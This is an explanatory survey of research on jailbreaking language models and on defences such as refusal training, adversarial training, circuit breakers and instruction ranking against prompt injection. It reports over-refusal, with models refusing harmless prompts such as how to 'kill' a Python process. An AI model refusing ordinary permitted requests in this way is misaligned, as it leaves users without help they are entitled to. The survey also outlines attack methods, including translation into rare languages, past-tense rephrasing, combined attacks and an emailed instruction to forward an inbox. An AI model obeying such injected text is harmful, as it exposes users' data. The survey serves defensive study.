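Languages with little text online offer a test of mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read some of them in pre-training, but most safety examples are in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that translating harmful requests into Zulu or Scots Gaelic obtained harmful answers from GPT-4 nearly half the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Attackers who could try several of these languages succeeded on about 79% of requests, while the success rate for each widely used language was below 15%.

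Commercial models have since improved. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 harmful requests to seven models from five developers, in English and four African languages. A DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to 17% of the requests in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili. No other model exceeded 10% in any language. In a 2023 study by other researchers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 83% of Kiswahili requests from the same collection.

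Attacks spread over several turns of conversation still worked. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people had gradually led a model towards a harmful answer. In English, the success rate ranged from 53% on Claude 3.5 Haiku to 84% on GPT-4o-mini. In Kiswahili, it ranged from 42% to 71%. The attacks worked at least as well in English, so their success came from the conversation rather than the language. The conversations came from a collection of successful jailbreaks, so these rates are higher than those for a typical attempt.

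Those results show that developers can largely stop attacks that rely on translation alone. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results do not show how the models of late 2026 behave. Other tests published in 2026 suggest that the improvement is uneven. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards were usually only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found a much larger gap, with refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35% to 55% in four target languages.

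Small open-weight models also refuse harmful requests much less often in rare languages. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three of these models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages, 78.9% in moderately common ones and 43.9% in rare ones. Google's Gemma refused 70% in rare languages, while Qwen refused 29%.

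### Requests in the past tense

A change of tense is less unusual as an input than a rare language, which makes the finding of Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* more surprising. They had a model rephrase each of 100 harmful requests, in ten categories, as a question about the past, up to 20 times. They then used GPT-4 to judge whether any of the resulting answers was harmful.

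| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |

The success rate of past-tense requests against GPT-4o fell to 65% when a stricter judge scored the responses, but the increase was large under every judge. The future tense was less effective, so a change in wording alone does not explain the result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety datasets may contain more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. Many questions about the past are harmless, which makes this weakness harder to correct than a failure to read encoded requests.

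GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 57% of requests on the first attempt and to 88% within 20 attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost every request would have succeeded within 20 attempts, so some requests must have been much more resistant than others. In most models, attacks almost always worked for requests about fraud and hacking. They worked less often for requests about harassment and disinformation, possibly because the latter contain more words that models associate with harm.

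Reasoning before answering did not solve the problem either. The judge rated answers from OpenAI's o1-preview as harmful for 78% of requests, and answers from o1-mini for 84%. The models' reasoning often included a statement that a request might be harmful, but then treated it as a question about history. Their answers tended to be less specific, however, and some would have been of little use to a criminal.

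The same study shows that progress against one attack may not extend to another. Earlier researchers had used computers to optimise strings of characters to defeat a different model. These strings worked for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% on GPT-4o. Rephrasing requests in the past tense worked for 65% on GPT-4o, according to the same judge. OpenAI had apparently fixed a known weakness while a simpler one remained. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to later ones.

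### Combining attacks

A model may resist two types of attack separately and still fail when an attacker uses both together. Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3 with a combination of three simple attacks that had worked on 0, 5 and 12 of their 32 requests when used alone. Trying all three separately could have worked on at most 17 requests, but the combination worked on 21. Adding more elements raised this to 26 or 27. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of known attacks, so developers cannot train on them all.

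Another test supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) of the firm Aladdin Security attacked gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They used ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm and counted the categories in which an attack succeeded. One technique alone succeeded in one category (14.3%), and a combination of three succeeded in five (71.4%).

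With only seven categories, chance could produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Shida and colleagues also reported results for only one of the three techniques on its own. One pair of techniques did as well as all three, so much of the effect may have come from a single strong technique rather than the combination. The researchers suggest that handling several tasks at once overloads the model's reasoning about safety, but they did not test this directly.

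### Safety training that changes only the opening of an answer

Researchers have also examined what safety training changes in a model's predictions. A model writes an answer one word fragment at a time, and each choice depends on the fragments before it. The measure of drift from the starting model, which training penalises, is therefore a sum over positions in the answer:

log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

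Here yₜ is the fragment at position t, π is the trained model and π₀ is the starting model. The model can get most of the reward for refusing even if training changes only the first few terms. Suppose the starting model opens its reply to a harmful request with an apology 10% of the time, and 99% of replies with this opening end in a refusal. If training raises the chance of the apology to 99.9%, the model will refuse about 99% of the time, but it may not have learned how to continue an answer that starts differently. In that case, an attack that gets the model past its usual opening would leave it almost as compliant as it was before training.

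In 2024 Qi and colleagues reported that safety training mostly changed the first few words of an answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) credits them with the first behavioural definition of this weakness, called shallow safety alignment. One way to measure it is to give the trained model and its base model the same harmful answer and compare their predictions at each position. If the training was shallow, the predictions differ sharply at the start and become similar soon afterwards.

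This diagnosis suggests training the model on answers that begin to comply and then switch to a refusal, so that it may learn to recover at any point. The controlled comparison by Wei and colleagues fits the same explanation, because changing only the opening that an attack specified reduced the number of requests on which it succeeded from seven to two.

### How models represent refusal

As a model processes a request, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A "direction" is a pattern across these numbers that can be present more or less strongly. Researchers look for a direction linked to refusal by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless requests.

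In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in the models they studied depended largely on one direction in the models' internal activity. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues obtained similar results in three models. Suppressing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests almost to zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Safety training can therefore produce behaviour that looks thorough but depends on a small part of the model's internal activity.

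#### Recognising harm without refusing

Aziz and colleagues also used this direction to find out why models fail in rare languages. A model might not detect that a request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and still answer. They scored each request's harmfulness by measuring how strongly the direction was present. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The models therefore had usable information about harm in many cases where they complied.

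However, scores were lower overall in rare languages. Suppose a model refuses requests that score above 5. If harmful requests average 8 in English and harmless ones average 2, the model handles both well. If the averages in Yoruba are 4 and 0, the score still separates the two groups, but the model answers most of the harmful requests.

The researchers tested this explanation by strengthening the direction, which restored many refusals in rare languages. Strengthening it for every request would also make the models refuse more harmless requests, so the researchers trained a small classifier to decide when to intervene, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each rare language. The intervention increased the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in these languages from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

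This result refines the idea of mismatched generalisation. In these models, knowledge of what is harmful had generalised to other languages better than refusal had. The models still answered some harmful requests after the direction was strengthened, so a low score does not explain every failure.

#### One direction or several

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) questioned the simplest version of the one-direction account. They studied 11 types of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including refusals of requests that involved crime or hate speech, that were incomplete, or that asked for something the model could not do.

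The researchers found a direction for each type of refusal and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, but it was close to 0 for several pairs. The directions for refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete requests.

Strengthening any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until they refused nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, such as whether they cited the law, expressed confusion or pointed out that they were not human. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into smaller features. They found a core set of features that many types of refusal shared and a larger set specific to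 a style or subject.

The two findings are compatible, because a single direction can control whether a model refuses even though refusal has a more complex structure inside the model. Both findings concern small open-weight models, since this work requires access to the weights. Larger models may have more redundant mechanisms.

### How the training method affects refusal

If refusal depends on a few fragile components, a different kind of training might spread it across more of the model. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three base models in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on sample answers. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

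They measured attack success with one attempt per prompt, on 2,000 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection and 420 simpler attacks and direct requests from the StrongREJECT collection. They measured over-refusal on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
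| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| With reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
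| With reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Preference optimisation | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced the worst combination in Llama, which refused 60% of the harmless prompts but still complied with almost half of the jailbreaks. Preference optimisation gave the best protection against WildJailbreak in all three models, but each then refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Preference optimisation needs a rejected answer for each training prompt, so it used a different set of prompts, and some of its advantage may come from the data.

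The training method also changed the models internally. In all three models, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than either was to the direction produced by training with reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked whether any method produced three properties at once:

- Refusal should be spread across many components, so that no small group of them is a point of failure.
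- Developers should be able to make the model safer without weakening its other abilities.
- Developers should be able to correct faults in its safety behaviour with small, local edits.

In Gemma, preference optimisation spread refusal fairly evenly, but the model refused too many harmless prompts, and editing a single component made this worse. Gemma trained with reasoning was easier to correct. Strengthening refusal in well-chosen layers reduced attack success by about 19 points while scores on a general knowledge test held steady. However, reasoning training also made the model write more before each answer, which raises the cost of using it. In Llama, even moderate strengthening ruined general ability. The version with ordinary supervised fine-tuning fell from 35.5% to zero on the knowledge test.

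Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, but they do not show that the three properties are incompatible in principle. They tested nine trained models of similar size and left out reinforcement learning, which most leading developers use. Their standard for the second property is also loose, because they count over-refusal against it even though the Gemma model that over-refused kept its score on the knowledge test when they adjusted its refusals.

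### The cost of refusing more

#### Measuring over-refusal

Models rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests, so researchers usually test for over-refusal with harmless prompts that look dangerous. XSTest, a widely used set of 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones, includes a question about how to "kill" a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. Llama 2 refused to answer, saying it could not help harm any living being.

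A model's over-refusal rate, or how often it refuses harmless prompts, depends heavily on the test, so the rate means little without the test's name. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared models on XSTest and on OR-Bench, a collection of about 81,000 mostly harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest.

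Words that refer to a group of people can also trigger refusals. On a set of statements about different groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish.

Two models with the same over-refusal rate can differ in how consistently they refuse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) used five paraphrases of each of 2,000 borderline but harmless prompts. It scored the inconsistency of each refusal by comparing the refused prompt with the most similar prompts that the model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals were highly inconsistent by this measure, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

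In both this kind of over-refusal and the past-tense weakness, a change of wording affects whether the model refuses, even though the meaning has hardly changed. Stricter training can make a model refuse more often without making its decisions follow the meaning of a request more closely.

#### Whether models that refuse more are safer

Al Hasan and Biswas compared over-refusal with harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives an unsafe answer. Across 21 open-weight models, the correlation on OR-Bench was almost zero (r = −0.032). The range of behaviour was wide:

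| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

A high refusal rate is not evidence of safety. Airavata refused more harmless prompts than any other model and still complied with many harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model does not need to refuse many harmless requests to decline plainly harmful ones.

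The two rates may still be related in general. With 21 models, a correlation near zero is compatible with true values between about −0.46 and +0.41. The result also depends on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation is about −0.40, which would mean that models that refuse more tend to comply less, but 20 models are too few to be confident of this either. Harmful compliance is also hard to measure. The two AI judges agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356), and measurement error makes a real correlation look weaker.

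The harmful prompts in OR-Bench were also fixed in advance, so the low rate for Qwen-2.5-7B is little evidence that it would resist a persistent attacker.

A comparison between models does not show what happens when a developer makes one model stricter. A developer with better data and methods may do better than a less skilled one at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, which can hide a trade-off that each of them faces. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this trade-off when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests phrased in the past tense. They mixed examples of refusals with ordinary conversations in different proportions, then tested the model on harmful requests kept out of the training data and on 100 harmless requests about similar subjects.

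| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success, 20 attempts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The first step reduced attack success by two-thirds with little downside. Eliminating the remaining successful attacks raised over-refusal to 22%, and adding more refusals after that only made the model less useful. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected that more training data would improve the trade-off. But their remedy worked because they already knew which kind of rewording to include.

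## Training models on attacks

Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed most of the past-tense weakness by training a model on examples of it. Developers apply the same method, adversarial training, to many other kinds of attack. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where it has a precise mathematical form.

### A problem within a problem

An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody would notice and still make a neural network mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described training against such attacks as one optimisation problem inside another:

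min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the image from a set S of allowed changes, such as altering each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. L is the loss, which is high when the model gets the label wrong, and E is the average over images. The attacker's inner problem is to find the allowed change that makes the loss highest, and the developer's outer problem is to find weights that keep the average loss low even after that change.

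If the loss stays low under the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model, even one nobody has thought of. This guarantee requires finding the worst allowed change, and Mądry and colleagues could not prove that they had found it. At each step of their search, they calculated which way to shift every pixel to raise the loss, shifted the pixels slightly, and pulled the image back inside the limit if it had gone too far. For several images, they ran this search from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at different altered images but very similar losses, so searches of this type probably could not find a much more damaging change.

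Training on the altered images worked well for simple pictures and less well for complex ones. Under the strongest attacks tested, the best network for handwritten digits still labelled more than 89% of images correctly, and the network for small colour photographs labelled 46% correctly. The guarantee also covers only the changes in S, so a network that withstands tiny changes to pixels may still mislabel a rotated photograph.

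### Why text is harder than images

For a language model, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal and δ is the attacker's change to the wording. The set S has no natural boundary. With images, a limit on pixel changes ensures that the altered picture still shows the same thing, but someone who wants forbidden instructions need not stay close to any original request. They can translate the request, present it as history or spread it over twenty messages. Changing a few words may also turn a harmful request into a harmless one that the model should answer, so the correct response can change with the wording.

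The inner search is also harder for text than for images. Pixel values vary smoothly, so a calculation can show which way to change them, but there is nothing halfway between two words. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. One well-known automatic attack needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a string of only 20 word fragments. Skilled people still regularly find attacks that automatic methods miss. A developer who has run an automatic search therefore has little reason to think it came close to finding the worst-case attack.

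### The practical loop

Developers approximate the inner problem with a red team, a group of people or programs that try to get forbidden answers from the model. A person or another model identifies the attempts that worked, and the developer pairs each one with the answer the model should have given. The developer retrains the model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary conversations so that it does not learn to refuse everything. The red team then attacks again, and the developer checks whether the model has become less useful. In the November 2025 update, Bengio reported that researchers had found ways to do this at larger scale and with better algorithms, but that attackers routinely devised new attacks that worked on new models.

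The formula explains why. Let A be the set of attacks that the red team has collected. A is a small part of S, so

max over δ in A of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Training lowers the left side, but the right side can stay high, and the procedure doesn't measure the difference. For images, the 100,000 restarts gave some evidence that the difference was small, but nobody has comparable evidence for text.

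Training a model on one kind of attack can protect it much less against another. A method called R2D2 generates optimised strings during training and trains the model to refuse despite them. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of the open-weight model Mistral 7B trained this way with the ordinary version. Optimised strings obtained harmful answers from the ordinary version 88.7% of the time and from the R2D2 version 7.8% of the time. When another language model rewrote the requests instead, the rates were 69.5% and 59.9%. The R2D2 version also scored lower on a test of conversational quality, at 6.0 compared with 7.6. The two versions differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison is rough.

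Protection sometimes carries over better than this. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining R2D2 with ordinary refusal training in Llama 2 lowered the success rate of rewritten requests from 17.7% to 6.5%. But the combined training took more than 6,500 times as many passes through the network as refusal training alone.

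### Attacking the model's internal activity

Sheshadri and colleagues proposed a search that takes less compute. Latent adversarial training looks for damaging changes to the activations inside the model rather than for damaging words. Activations vary smoothly, as pixels do, so the step-by-step search works again. Many differently worded attacks may also have similar effects inside the model, in which case training against one internal change could protect against all of them.

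To write this down, split the model into a first part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. The simulated attacker looks for the change δ that makes a particular harmful answer h most likely:

δ* = the δ, no larger than a set limit, that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), h)

The developer then trains the model to refuse anyway, with y as the refusal:

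min over θ of the average of L(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

In the experiments, the attacker could change only the prompt's activations, at four evenly spaced layers. The researchers also trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. The table shows their results for Llama-3 8B. The last column combines refusal training with changes to both the activations and the numerical form in which words enter the network.

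| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With internal attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised string | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Optimised string after many examples | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounted for much of the improvement. However, it made the model more vulnerable to rewritten requests, and adding the internal attacks corrected this. The full method needed about nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 needed over 700 times as many as the full method. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

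Sheshadri and colleagues broke the trained model by hand, though they found it fairly hard. Within weeks, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported a more thorough test, in which experienced testers attacked four defences through an ordinary chat window, using 240 harmful requests. Up to three testers tried each request, with at most 30 minutes each. The researchers also ran six automatic attacks on latent adversarial training and two of the other defences. Against each of these three, the human testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of all six automatic attacks combined.

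About 92% of the testers' successes took more than one message, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly tested single-message attacks. Of the four defences, latent adversarial training slowed the testers down the most, with a successful attack taking 17.3 minutes on average. Some testers also reported that the model refused harmless questions, especially once it had refused a harmful one.

### Circuit breakers

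Zou and colleagues instead observed that harmful answers are a narrower set than the countless attacks that can elicit them. Their method, circuit breaking, therefore disrupts the internal activity that produces harmful answers rather than targeting the attacks.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy on two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. If a₀(x) stands for the activations of the frozen copy on a text x, and a(x) for those of the copy in training, the two losses are

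rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of a₀(x) and a(x)), for harmful text

retain loss = distance between a₀(x) and a(x), for ordinary text

The first loss reaches zero when the activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text from changing. Training begins with all the weight on the first loss and gradually moves weight to the second until both count equally. If an attacker gets the finished model to start a harmful answer, the model's activations are disrupted and it often produces gibberish.

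In the first tests of circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues tried direct requests and nine kinds of attack on Llama-3 8B. The average success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. For attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the answer, the success rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, so the method also addressed the weakness of safety training that changes only an answer's opening. A model called Cygnet, which combined circuit breakers with related methods, averaged 0.8%.

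These results did not hold up under stronger attacks. A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated one of the original tests, in which the attacker directly alters the numerical form of the input. Zou and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of 9.6% for Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler raised it to 51.7% with a better search procedure and starting point, and to 100% by also sampling several answers per request. The attack requires access to the model's weights, so it mainly threatens open-weight models. It also worked every time on three models without circuit breakers, so it does not show that circuit breakers are worse than other methods.

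Every automatic text-based attack had failed on Cygnet in the original tests, but the testers working with Li and colleagues obtained harmful answers from it for 70.4% of requests, without access to the weights. They succeeded more often on Cygnet than on the model with circuit breakers alone, although Cygnet had done better against automatic attacks. Several testers succeeded against the model with circuit breakers alone by changing the vocabulary of the conversation, so the training had probably tied the disruption partly to particular words. One tester complained that the defence also blocked legitimate requests on nearby topics. The set of harmful answers was evidently broader than the method's designers assumed.

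### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences, one of which was circuit breakers. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. The group chose an attack suited to each defence, let the attacker adapt to the defence's responses and did not limit computing power in advance.

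| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that detect attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks that the attacker does not know about | 2 | One failed every time, the other 95% of the time once the attacker knew its design |

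MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains a model to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people collectively found a successful attack for every case in a selected set, while an automatic search succeeded on 69% of them.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works, because its designers may have trained it on similar examples and real attackers will try something else. In their experience, defences with near-zero reported success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. They recommend that designers try as hard as they can to break their own defence, give human attackers full details of it, and treat a failure to break it as the best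 available evidence that it works. Such a failure still shows only that these particular attackers did not succeed. Because AI judges can also be fooled, the group checked its successful attacks by hand.

The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because each faced a different test. They also don't measure how much effort an attack takes, because the group wanted to know only whether each defence could be broken. Adversarial training may still be useful despite these results. With images, it has produced real robustness when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, although only against the kinds of attack they searched for. The three trained defences had relied on examples from weaker or fixed methods.

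### Prompt injection and the ranking of instructions

Two of those three defences were meant to stop prompt injection, which is harder to rule out by definition than an ordinary jailbreak. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to summarise new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of text, so it has to learn to distinguish commands from data, which a conventional program keeps separate.

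Developers train the model to rank instructions by their source, an approach Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2024. Instructions from the operator, the business that set up the agent, rank above those from the user. Both rank above anything in an email, web page or tool's output. The training examples include conflicts between sources, and training rewards the model for carrying out the legitimate task and ignoring the lower-ranked instruction. The model also needs examples without a conflict, or it would learn to ignore a user's reasonable requests.

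This training can't simply teach a model to disregard every instruction it finds in a document, because an agent installing software, for example, has to follow the steps in the manual. The ranking also works only if the model can tell where text came from, and attackers exploit this by writing text that imitates a higher-ranked source. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their successful attacks on trained defences relied on such imitation.

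Imitation was also one of the most common strategies in a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records system. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, with repeated successes against each of the 22 models the agents ran on.

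Attacks that hid instructions in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, at 36.8% against 4.2%. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the others. More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally more resistant.

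### How far success rates have fallen

Gray Swan turned the best attacks from the contest into a benchmark, which developers then used to test new models. Bengio's figure of about 50% success within ten attempts comes from this benchmark. If attempts were independent, that would mean a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt.

Later figures from the same benchmark show that repeated attempts are not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt against that Anthropic model, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The model resisted some attacks much better than others, so repeated attempts helped attackers less than the formula predicts.

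Developers report such tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced the 2025 benchmark, because its models had been scoring at or near the maximum, with a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 settings. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt against Opus 5 and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, failed 43.9% of the time.

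These attacks were fixed in advance, so the lesson from Nasr and colleagues applies. Anthropic also reported a test in which professional attackers wrote injections for a web-browsing agent. The test gave attackers ten attempts in each of 129 settings, so it is the closest match to the 2025 figure. The results below are for models that reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards.

| Model | Successful attempts | Settings broken within ten attempts |
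|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 63% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 7% |

On this evidence, the rate of successful attacks within ten attempts has fallen from about 50% to below 10% for the best models. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two tests used different attacks and settings. Relying on one benchmark can also be misleading. Mythos 5 failed 2.6% of the time within 15 attempts on the fixed attacks, but the professionals attacked it successfully in more than half of the browser environments.

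When Anthropic switched on its strongest filters, no attack on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 succeeded in the browser test. That result reflects the whole system, not just training. The effect of training alone is becoming harder to see in published figures. For example, in its later card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested prompt injection with a safeguard that can pass a blocked request to an older model.

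Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Opus 5 did much better in a similar interface test, where attackers broke one of 14 settings. In coding, they broke 13 of 40 settings within 200 attempts each, although only 0.56% of attempts succeeded. The coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might do better.

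Comparing companies is harder still because they do not publish the same tests, as VentureBeat found when it compared the safety documents of four developers. Public contests help because everyone attacks the models under the same rules. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes grew steadily throughout the contest, and participants did not appear to be running out of attacks.

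In the most recent contest, from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports attack success rates per attempt from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Across all models, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 3.4% in the 2025 contest and 3.2% in the one that Dziemian and colleagues describe. The contests differed in their tasks, models and ways of counting attempts, so these averages cannot establish a trend. But improvement is much clearer in the best models than in the average across all models.

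### Whether a higher cost for attackers is enough

Defenders can accept all this and still argue that security rarely requires making attacks impossible. A lock is useful if it takes a burglar longer to open than the contents are worth. If attempts are independent, cutting the success rate of each from 6.7% to 0.2% raises the average number an attacker needs from about 15 to 500. Anthropic's tests let attackers know the exact setting they were attacking and try repeatedly without risking detection. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually lack that knowledge and are more likely to be detected if they keep trying. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tested, still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

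The argument is most convincing when an attacker loses something with each failed attempt. Someone who tries hundreds of jailbreaks from one account spends time on each and risks losing the account. But a prompt injection on a public web page takes its author the same effort however many agents read it. If a million agents read the page and 0.2% obeyed the injection, it would compromise 2,000 of them.

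Attackers can also share what they find. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that, with small changes, worked in 21 of their 41 settings and on models from several developers. Even if retraining never covers every attack, it limits how long a shared attack keeps working. Gray Swan speeds up retraining by giving developers the attacks that succeeded against their own models.

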